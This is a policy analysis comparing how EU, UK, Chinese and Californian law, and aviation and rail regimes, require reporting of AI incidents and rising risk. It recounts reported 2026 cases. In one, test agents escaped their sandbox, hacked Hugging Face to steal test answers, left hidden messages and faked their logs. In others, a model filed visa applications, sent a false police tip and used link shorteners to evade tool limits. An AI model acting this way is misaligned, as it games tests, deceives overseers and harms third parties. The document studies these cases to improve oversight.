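Each signatory must also write a safety framework, which sets out how it manages systemic risk and can give some earlier warning. The signatory must approve the framework within four weeks of its Article 52 notification and give the AI Office access within five business days of approving it. The framework divides risks into tiers, mostly by what a model can do, and must include the company's estimate of when it will have a model in a higher tier than any of its existing ones. An official who read in October that a developer expected a big jump in hacking ability by spring would at least know to ask about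 it in January. However, the estimate can be a wide range of dates, and the company makes it before it has the test result.

### Updating the report when risk rises

The closest thing in EU rules to a duty to report a changed risk profile is Measure 7.6 of the Code. A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for accepting the risk "has been materially undermined". The European Commission's chapter gives five examples of such grounds:

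1. One of the conditions that the developer listed in advance has come true.
2. The model's capabilities or behavior have changed materially, or will, for instance through more training, new tools or more computing power while it runs.
3. People are using the model in materially different ways, or will be.
4. The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
5. New developments suggest that the original risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

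Of these, only a serious incident requires harm to have occurred. The fourth covers near misses, for which the Code doesn't require a separate incident report. It also extends to similar models, so a near miss at one company could oblige a competitor to reconsider its own report. The fifth covers cases in which people learn more about an unchanged model, such as when a researcher finds a way to defeat its safeguards.

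The first ground deserves more attention than it gets. A developer that learns something awkward has an incentive to decide that it isn't material. That is harder to do if the developer told the AI Office before release exactly what would change its mind. But the developer writes these conditions, and they work only if they are specific.

### Better tools and no incident

Suppose that in May a developer releases a model that can find flaws in software but needs an expert to turn them into attacks. On June 1, the developer learns that someone has published a free tool that lets the model do both without help. As far as anyone knows, no one has used the tool in an attack.

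Article 52 requires nothing new, because the developer already notified the Commission of the model and adding a tool doesn't increase the computing power used in training. Article 55 requires no incident report, because there has been no harm. It does require the developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the developer can do that without telling anyone.

If the developer has signed the Code, it must update the Model Report, because the Code lists access to additional tools as an example of grounds for an update. The deadline is much less clear. The Code says that a developer should finish an update "within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for it. The developer must then give the AI Office access within five business days of the update being "confirmed", which means approved under the developer's own procedures. If the new assessment and the approvals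 took six weeks, the developer would confirm the update on July 13 and the AI Office would have access by July 20. If they took twelve weeks, the AI Office would have access by August 31.

The five-day deadline is therefore less strict than it looks, because it applies only to finished updates and doesn't limit how long a company can take to finish one. However, a developer must update the reports for its most capable models on the market at least every six months, which here would mean in November. There is an exception if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.

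The rule is stricter if the developer adds the tool to its own product. The developer must then complete a full risk assessment and update the report before customers get the new version. The AI Office might still not see the update until a few days after launch, because the developer has the same five business days to send it.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the time open, because a full assessment involves new tests and could be wrong if rushed. Kodama and Chen note that the Code recommends giving evaluation teams at least twenty business days with a model before release, so six weeks for a serious reassessment would not be slow. The incident rules solve this problem by asking for a short report quickly and a complete one later, but the update rule does not require the developer to send a preliminary warning on, say, June 6.

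### Who has signed, and what binds the others

Signatories of the safety chapter include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta declined to sign. As Kodama and Chen explain, the Act still binds Meta if it offers a sufficiently large model in the EU, but the company has to show by "alternative adequate means" that it complies. In its guidelines, the Commission says it expects such a company to explain how its measures meet the Act's requirements, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. The Commission also warns that the company may face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about what the company is doing.

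The notification and incident duties legally bind every developer of such a model, while the Model Report and its updates are one accepted way to show compliance. A company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that it manages systemic risk properly without reporting dangerous findings unprompted. The AI Office might disagree, but it would have to rely on the Act's general duty to assess and reduce risk, which doesn't mention reporting.

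Even for signatories, the update rule has only indirect legal force. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, but a late update is only evidence that the company may have done so. In California, by contrast, a large developer that breaks a promise in its own published framework has broken the law.

### A separate rule for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the Act also requires reports of serious incidents, with deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days, similar to the Code's. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts emergency patients or screens job applicants. The system's provider usually reports to a national market surveillance authority rather than the AI Office. If a patient-sorting tool built on a general-purpose model contributed to a patient's death, the tool's maker could have to file a report under Article 73, and the model's developer another under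 Article 55.

Article 73 also focuses on harm that has already happened, so it would not require developers to report a rise in risk. It applies to little so far. The EU has postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which national body would be their single point of contact, a step due in August 2025.

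### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

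The Commission can also demand documents, test models itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. It has reportedly opened a complaints tool for the public and a confidential channel for people who work with AI companies and want to report violations. The power to demand information partly makes up for the gaps in the reporting duties. Once officials learn from an Article 52 notification that a model exists, they can ask for its test results without waiting for its release. However, this depends on officials thinking to ask, and a duty to report is meant for cases in which nobody does.

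The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. By mid-October, Euronews was treating such incidents as the first real test of the rules (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

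The AI Office needs enough skilled staff to make good use of what it receives, because a Model Report full of raw test outputs takes time and skill to read. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter praised the office's staff but worried that there were too few of them, always working to urgent deadlines. The experts recommended 100 staff for the office's AI safety unit.

### The United Kingdom

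The UK has no law that requires developers to report incidents or dangerous findings. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many leading models, but it depends on companies' cooperation. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) said that the institute was not seeking to impose requirements on developers and wanted to help industry establish best practice.

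A House of Commons committee thinks this isn't enough. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, lists the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework and recommends ways to close each one. The committee praises the institute but objects that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies will disclose incidents or give access to models before release. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

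Two of the other gaps bear more directly on a rise in risk. The committee found that the UK lacks legal powers to obtain access to models and has insufficient controls on how companies use models internally before release. A duty to report only incidents would close neither gap. In the opening example, the institute would hear about the January result only if the developer told it or had invited it to help with the tests. The committee's recommendations don't bind the government.

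### China

China's reporting duties come from rules on online content and cybersecurity, and none is designed for a model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. This duty covers what the model has produced, not what it could do.

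The 2021 rules on security flaws in network products are a closer parallel, because they impose a duty to report a hazard. Makers of software and hardware have two days to report a newly discovered flaw in their own products to the industry ministry, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The duty might cover a bug in the software that runs a developer's model. Applying it to the hacking model's test result would be a stretch, because the danger there comes from how well the model works, not from a flaw.

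## Did the AI incidents of 2026 have to be reported?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into another company's systems. California officials concluded that SB 53, the only one of the three state laws then in force, did not require OpenAI to report the attack, but it was reportable in the European Union. Anthropic later disclosed smaller incidents, including one in which a model filed visa applications with the US government. These probably did not have to be reported in either place.

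### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a public platform where people share AI models and datasets. Its attackers were AI agents, models that carry out long tasks without supervision, and they were taking an OpenAI test of hacking ability. OpenAI ran the test in an isolated environment. To measure the most the models could do, it had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to take them.

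The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in November. The public learned about it in stages:

- *July 16.* Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems.
- *July 21.* OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible.
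- *Late July.* Hugging Face published a 23-page report and OpenAI added some details, as Fortune (2026) recounts.
- *August 26.* OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own assessment (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI went public within three weeks of the attack, but it is less clear how long the company took to notice it. In July, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. The attorney general writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the company's own testing. These accounts may be compatible, since a security team can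 notice unusual activity without realizing what it is.

OpenAI's disclosure seems to have been voluntary in the United States. But it is weak evidence that developers will volunteer bad news, because the victim had already gone public and investigators might well have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway.

OpenAI may have had earlier warnings. It has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The attorney general alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. If OpenAI saw the signs and ignored them, a duty triggered by a finding could have alerted the authorities before the attack, but the duty would never have started if the company missed them.

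### Was it a critical safety incident?

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the attack against the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of its four categories require actual harm of a kind that did not occur here, such as death or injury. The fourth covers a model deceiving its own developer. Writing in July, before the technical reports came out, they found every element of that category uncertain.

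The first question is whether the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. They bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass the company's test with stolen answers, which looks a lot like cheating. In July, outsiders couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide this or had simply used every means available to solve the task. The METR and Redwood report later made the case for deception much stronger. According to Mission Local's summary of the findings, the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs.

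The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, but only on set problems in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena think this element is arguably met, because the test was not meant to provoke an attack on a real company. A developer's lawyer could reply that rewarding models for defeating security measures in a test also encourages them to defeat the tester's own. I think the lawyer's reading is weaker, but a court might disagree.

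The hardest requirement to meet is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", meaning a greater risk of an event with mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena consider the attack too remote from such an event, since it injured nobody and cost relatively little. They add that autonomous hacking potentially makes models more dangerous, but that most capability improvements do too.

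They may concede too much here. The legal definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and this incident was such an attack. OpenAI wrote that the incident "implies these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings", so it seems to have raised its estimate of the risk. Still, stealing test answers is far less serious than causing a billion dollars in damage, and a developer could reasonably doubt that the theft shows a model could cause that much damage.

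An incident is reportable only if it meets every element, so doubt about each one lowers the overall chance. If each of these three elements independently had a 70% chance of being met, the chance of a reportable incident would be about 34%.

### What California concluded

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". METR and Redwood published their findings about the faked logs 16 days later. The office's conclusion is defensible on the catastrophic-risk element alone, but the public evidence on deception was still very incomplete when it reached that conclusion.

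Few others seemed happy with the result. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company had an interest in a stronger law because a developer that discloses voluntarily attracts more scrutiny than competitors that stay quiet.

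State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would have required developers to report certain incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including some in which a model acted on its own. SB 1047 did not require deception, so Wiener is probably right that the attack would have fit its terms more easily. But the word "demonstrably" would have left room for much the same argument about how much the attack proved.

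California's attorney general sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, alleging that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports and notified the affected organizations, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found (Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

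Reports under SB 53 are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI had reported any of the 80 incidents. It may not have had to. Each was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but SB 53's loss-of-control category applies only if someone dies or is injured.

### Why the EU's rules covered it

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the attack, and Bastians and Herbosch conclude that it was reportable under the EU AI Act. The Act counts serious harm to property as a serious incident, and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. A break-in at another company fits these rules fairly naturally, because nobody has to show that the model deceived its developer or that a catastrophe has become more likely.

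Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents may not be reportable, and the wording of the rules suggests how. If a developer stopped the next group of agents after they left their test environment but before they broke into anything, that would be a near miss. A developer that had signed the Code might then have to update its report on the model, but it would have no serious incident to report.

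The next attack might also involve only a model that the developer never intends to sell. Article 2 of the Act excludes research and testing on models before they go on the market, but the preamble says that the incident duty covers a model's development. It isn't clear whether the duty applies to a prototype that is only ever used for research. The Hugging Face attack was an easier case because it involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the prototype.

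A company that has not signed the Code could also argue that a break-in with little lasting damage does not meet the Act's own definition. Meta could make this argument, because it declined to sign and has since disclosed that its AI systems gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

### The visa applications

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several kinds of unwanted behavior, including a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, which Anthropic didn't name. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), a State Department official said that a model under test had filed 20 non-immigrant visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed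 none of them, and the model did not compromise any of the department's systems.

The same round of disclosures included a false tip about an unsolved murder that a model had sent to Philadelphia police. The police form marked the tip as spam, but the department called the delay in being notified "unacceptable". Anthropic found the tip only in late September, while rechecking test results, according to Izvestia Ukraine's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок* (2026).

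Neither case looks like a critical safety incident. Nobody was hurt, the model misled government agencies rather than its developer, and a fake visa application is weak evidence of a risk of mass death. The EU's definition probably doesn't cover them either, because wasting an official's time is not serious harm. The White House demand for immediate disclosure would cover them, but the White House issued it in response to these incidents.

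Anthropic took much longer to disclose the visa applications than OpenAI took to disclose the attack:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the developer disclosed it | Time from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | July | By July 21; accounts of the exact timing differ | July 21, publicly | Less than three weeks |
| First visa application | May | By early October, in an internal review | October 8, to the State Department | More than four months |
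| Other 19 applications | August | By early October, in an internal review | October 8, to the State Department | Five to ten weeks |

Anthropic published its report a day after telling the State Department. If it found the applications at about the same time as the police tip, most of the delay came before discovery, so a deadline that starts at discovery would have done little to shorten it. New York's "reasonable belief" standard might start the deadline sooner. A developer with unread evidence in its test records arguably has the necessary facts, though it could object that it can't hold a belief based on evidence it hasn't read.

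One company's disclosure may also help others find their own problems. On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the live internet during security tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic had discovered the faulty setup only the week before, through additional monitoring. It would make sense for a developer to check its own tests after reading about a competitor's, though the timing could be a coincidence.

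Some incidents become public without the developer disclosing them. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. The report appeared at least roughly three months later.

### Proof before the report

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the state laws get the order of events backward. They write, "The purpose of incident reporting is to produce that information", meaning information about whether a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous. Under the fourth category, a developer has to report an incident only if it already demonstrates those things.

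In July, the best argument against a duty to report the Hugging Face attack was that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. The evidence came out in late August, after OpenAI chose to let outside researchers investigate. The researchers covered only 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, and agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. If OpenAI had refused to let them in, the first element might still be in doubt, and the company would have had a better case for not reporting.

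A report would have alerted officials that there was something to ask about, but it would not have settled these questions by itself, because the states require little more than a date and a short statement. The EU's staged reporting largely avoids the problem, because a reasonable suspicion is enough for the first report and the analysis can come later.

### The case for a high bar

California's Office of Emergency Services defends the narrow definition. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all security incidents involving AI companies. A small office that can examine a few serious reports properly would struggle with hundreds of trivial ones. Under a loose definition, developers might have to report incidents like those in one of the four categories in Anthropic's October disclosure, where Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on a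 tool for fetching web pages. That hardly needs an emergency agency's attention. A clear rule also helps developers tell whether they have broken it.

This is a good argument against requiring a report every time a model evades a restriction. It is a much weaker defense of leaving out the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI itself called "unprecedented". According to a California State Assembly analysis, the reporting system was meant to track "severe or high-risk events", and the attack seems to have been one. The workload also depends on what each report must contain. Arnold and Llerena argue that when reports are as short as the states require, the law can cover more events. Even 80 short statements from one company would be manageable.

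California's threshold for reporting is also less clear than its defenders suggest. Death and injury are easy to recognize, but the only category that can apply before anyone is hurt depends on contested ideas about deception and future catastrophe. A simpler rule could require a report whenever a model under test gains unauthorized access to another organization's systems. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face attack on the day OpenAI learned of it, and would not have required reports about link shorteners.

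## How does aviation report newly found danger?

Aviation rules list many of the events that airlines and aircraft makers must report. If a plane catches fire in the air or lands on the wrong runway, the airline must tell the authorities even if nobody was hurt. It doesn't first have to work out whether the event made a catastrophe more likely. Aviation law also gives airlines, manufacturers and, in Europe, individual workers overlapping duties to report, so the authorities can learn of a danger even if one of them fails to report it.

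The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this arrangement can still fail. During development, Boeing made one of the plane's automatic systems much more powerful. Key officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, did not find out, and two crashes killed 346 people. In 2020 Congress responded with a rule that comes close to a duty to report a changed risk profile.

### Who must report what

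| Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft operators | An accident or a listed serious incident | Immediately, plus a written report within 10 days of an accident | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) |
| US manufacturers | The company determines that a defect has caused, or could cause, a listed problem | 24 hours | FAA |
| Individual aviation workers in the EU | An occurrence that may pose a significant risk | 72 hours | Usually their employer |
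| Aviation organizations in the EU | The same | 72 hours | National authority or the EU's aviation safety agency |

The American rule for operators is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*. An operator is anyone who causes or authorizes a flight, such as the plane's owner. The rule defines an incident broadly, as an occurrence that "affects or could affect the safety of operations", but only the incidents it lists require immediate notice, so operators rarely need to interpret this phrase. The list includes in-flight fires, failures of the flight controls and the loss of more than half of a plane's cockpit displays. It also covers some near misses, such as an automatic collision warning that the crew must obey to avert a substantial risk of hitting another plane. The NTSB added to the list in a 2010 rule with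 the same title.

The first notice can be brief and need describe the damage only "so far as is known". The operator must also preserve the wreckage, the flight recordings and its internal documents about the event. A similar rule for AI would cover activity logs, which were important evidence about the attack on Hugging Face.

FAA (1970) created a separate duty for manufacturers. The current version, in the FAA's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, lists 13 kinds of problem, including engine failures, brake failures and leaks of flammable fluid near a source of ignition. A manufacturer must report a defect that has caused one of these. It must also report a defect that *could* cause one, if the product has already left the company's quality system. This is a duty to report a hazard, and the manufacturer must comply within 24 hours.

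However, the 24 hours begin when the manufacturer "has determined" that a reportable problem exists. A manufacturer that is still investigating may have nothing to report, like an AI developer that cannot yet rule out a dangerous capability. The hazard duty also doesn't cover a flaw that the company finds before the product leaves the factory. This gap is reasonable if the FAA learns about such flaws when it reviews the design, but the 737 MAX shows that the FAA may not.

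US airlines also report mechanical problems to the FAA. The Code of Federal Regulations gives them 96 hours after each daily reporting period to do so. The FAA can therefore learn about a problem with a part from both its manufacturer and the airline that uses it.

### Measuring a rise in risk

In one area, the FAA requires manufacturers to track a risk as a number. Some two-engine planes are approved to fly far from any airport, where losing both engines would be especially dangerous. The makers of these planes and their engines must report every month how often the engines shut down in flight across the worldwide fleet. The target is at most one shutdown per 50,000 engine-hours for planes approved to fly up to three hours from an airport, and one per 100,000 for planes approved to fly farther.

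If the rate stays at or below the target for long enough, the FAA may let the manufacturer report quarterly instead. Tying the reporting interval to the rate is sensible because a company with a worse record has to report more often, and it also makes a rise in risk easy to see. But it works only because engines of the same type run for hundreds of thousands of hours under similar conditions.

### Binding individuals as well as companies

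The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) covers any event that endangers people or an aircraft, or that could do so "if not corrected or addressed". It requires a report if the event may represent a significant risk and falls into a listed category, such as structural defects. Voluntary systems collect information about other hazards.

The regulation requires reports from individuals, including pilots, air traffic staff, ground crew and people who design, build or maintain aircraft. They have 72 hours to report after becoming aware of an event, and usually do so through their employer. The employer then has 72 hours after becoming aware of the event to tell the authority. If an AI law used the same deadlines and covered test results, the tester in the opening example would have to report internally by January 13, and the developer would have to tell the authority by January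 16.

If the company's analysis identifies a safety risk, it must send any preliminary results and planned fixes within 30 days of the worker's report. It should normally send the final results within three months. If the company's response is inadequate, the authority must make sure it does more.

A worker may be reporting their own mistake, so the regulation limits how others can use the report. Authorities may not use reports to assign blame, and they generally may not bring proceedings over an unintentional violation that they learned of only through a report. This protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct or the most serious negligence, and national criminal law can override it. Someone who deliberately fails to file a required report can lose protection and face penalties.

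None of the AI laws in California, New York, Illinois or the EU imposes this kind of duty on individual staff, though California protects some who choose to report.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had a close call while approaching an airport near Washington. United told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *CALLBACK* newsletter, there was no system for sharing such details with other airlines. That December, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain on a similar approach, killing all 92 people on board.

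The FAA wanted a way to collect and share such warnings, but that meant asking pilots to confess mistakes to an agency that could take away their licenses. The FAA recognized that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the program, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run the system.

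The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in 1976 and is voluntary. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA an account of an unsafe event or a hazardous situation.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience screen it within five working days. If it describes a serious hazard, NASA can alert an organization able to fix the problem, without identifying the reporter.
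3. NASA combines reports about the same event and selects some for detailed analysis. An analyst may call the reporter to clarify what happened.
4. NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, which serves as proof of filing, and deletes the identifying details from its records.
5. The anonymized account goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

In return, the FAA agrees not to fine reporters or suspend their licenses for a violation if they meet four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years, and the person must have sent the report within 10 days. The FAA can still put the violation on the person's record.

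By the end of 2023, ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports, including 106,087 that year. NASA had sent 7,436 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Some alerts led to modest but useful changes. After one, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway in bad weather.

ASRS has two main limits. It cannot order anyone to fix anything, so its alerts work only if others cooperate. And because people choose whether to file reports, the reports can't reliably show how common a danger is, which makes ASRS much better at revealing an unknown hazard than at measuring whether a known one has grown. A reference article, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, warns that people often treat the database as statistically valid when it is not. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, for instance, presumably because the pandemic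 grounded so many planes. An increase could mean that flying has become more dangerous, or only that more people have heard of the program.

### Why railroads did not follow

The Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS in 2007 with its Confidential Close Call Reporting System. Like ASRS, the program has NASA process its reports and protects workers who report mistakes. But the GAO, Congress's audit agency, found in *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022) that only 23 of nearly 800 US railroads had joined as of August 2022. None of the largest freight railroads had joined, and about 77% of eligible workers had no access.

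The main difference is that anyone can report to ASRS, whereas a railroad worker can use the rail program only if the employer has signed an agreement with the government and any relevant unions. GAO asked 14 railroads outside the program why they had not joined:

- Ten already had their own reporting systems. Those systems generally don't share what they learn with other railroads, which was the problem that ASRS was created to solve.
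- Six objected to the limits on discipline, and some of these feared that workers would report incidents just to escape punishment.
- Five thought the information came too slowly. NASA waits at least 30 days before passing on a report, to protect the reporter's identity.
- Five doubted that reports would stay confidential. One small railroad said it had so few employees and incidents that people could guess who had reported.

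Even participants had trouble. One team trying to find the cause of an incident received a report containing only the words "I was speeding." At another railroad, the team spent most of its meetings debating whether a small share of the reports qualified for protection.

In March 2023, all the largest freight railroads promised to join. In January 2024, Norfolk Southern agreed to a trial covering about 1,000 workers (US Department of Transportation, *USDOT and FRA Continue Pressing on Rail Safety*, 2024). The industry's trade group wanted railroads to be able to discipline workers who reported the same violation twice in five years, and said that aviation had such a rule (Fortune, 2024). If the group meant ASRS, the comparison is loose, because the FAA looks at whether it has already found someone in violation and doesn't hold earlier reports against them.

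Kelley (2025) found that only Norfolk Southern and BNSF had begun even partial trials, and that a federal working group formed to negotiate with the railroads had disbanded. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads* listed 21 participants in August 2026.

The program seems useful where it exists. Kelley cites studies in which it reduced accidents by about 20%, though the railroads that volunteer may take safety more seriously anyway. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026), which examined a trial at one large freight railroad, found that many workers didn't trust the promise of confidentiality. The trial was first planned to last only a year, and the railroad had dropped earlier safety projects after about that long. Lessons also tended to stay at the site where they were learned. One team replaced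 outdated terminology that was probably causing confusion elsewhere too, but nobody replaced it across the rest of the railroad.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In the original design, MCAS activated only in unusual high-speed maneuvers. It needed signals of both a steep nose angle and strong acceleration, and it could move the horizontal part of the tail by about 0.6 degrees at a time.

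In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS, until then a minor system for rare situations, to low speeds. The company removed the acceleration condition, so a false reading from a single sensor could activate the system, and raised the limit on tail movement to about 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate repeatedly. As a result, it could overpower a crew soon after takeoff.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change. But Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing it, and key FAA engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need said they didn't know about it. A duty to tell "the FAA" is therefore not enough if the information reaches people who don't see why it matters.

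Boeing also had a strong reason to keep training requirements low. The House Transportation Committee found in 2020 that the company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. That November, he noticed in a simulator that the system operated at low speeds. He told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", but he did not correct the record. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, though a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

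Boeing also had a warning from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The House investigators found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

In August 2017, after airlines had started flying the 737 MAX, Boeing learned that a warning light for disagreements between the plane's two nose-angle sensors didn't work on most of the aircraft. The company decided that the light wasn't necessary for safety and planned to fix it in 2020. It told the FAA only after Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The manufacturers' 24-hour rule did little to help, because it depended on Boeing determining that the defect could cause a listed problem.

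### The safety reviewers inside Boeing

The FAA had delegated much of its certification work to about 1,500 Boeing employees authorized to act for the agency. An FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw their work. The employees were supposed to check Boeing's designs as the FAA would, but Boeing chose, paid and managed them, and their careers depended on the company.

In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the delegated reviewers who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure. The House investigators found several cases in which reviewers knew about a safety concern but didn't report it to the FAA. In some of these cases, a reviewer raised the concern only inside Boeing.

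AI developers' internal safety teams are in a similar position, except that they have no delegated public authority. A reporting duty that relies on them will work better if they can contact the government directly, without asking a manager whose product the report would harm.

### What Congress added in 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law in December 2020. It requires companies that hold or seek approval for a large airplane design to give the FAA "safety critical information", even when the agency has delegated the review. This includes:

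- how any system that can change the plane's flight path without a command from the crew works, and how it can fail
- any failure or operating condition that the company expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results
- the safety assessments of these systems

The company must then disclose any newly discovered information, or any change in design or analysis, that would "materially alter" what it has already submitted. The law sets a penalty of up to $1 million for each knowing violation. It also gives the FAA a say in who serves as a delegated reviewer and prohibits supervisors from interfering with the reviewers' work.

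These rules would have covered the expansion of MCAS in 2016 and probably the 2012 simulator test. They might not have covered the broken warning light, since Boeing could have argued that the defect wasn't material. The statute leaves the FAA to decide when companies must submit updates, rather than setting a deadline itself.

Disclosure doesn't guarantee a good decision either. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew about MCAS and estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

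### What would work for AI

The 2020 law is probably aviation's most useful precedent for reporting a rise in an AI model's risk. The duty to report depends on whether new information changes what the company has already told the regulator, which is easier to determine than whether a product is dangerous in general. The EU Code of Practice's rule for updating Model Reports works in a similar way. But this approach needs a good first report, because a developer that has told a state almost nothing about a model can learn a lot without making its earlier statements wrong.

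Lists of reportable events, such as break-ins by a model or thefts of its weights, would also carry over fairly well to AI. Like the NTSB, a regulator could add to the list as it learned more.

Lists of defects are harder to adapt to AI. The FAA approves an aircraft's design before passengers fly on it, so engineers have a standard for judging whether something has gone wrong. AI models generally have no approved design, and a dangerous ability may not be a malfunction. A rate like one engine shutdown per 50,000 hours would also be hard to set for AI. Developers replace their models every few months and people use them for very different tasks, so past failures are a weaker guide to future ones. A model with no recorded failures could still be able to help with a catastrophic attack.

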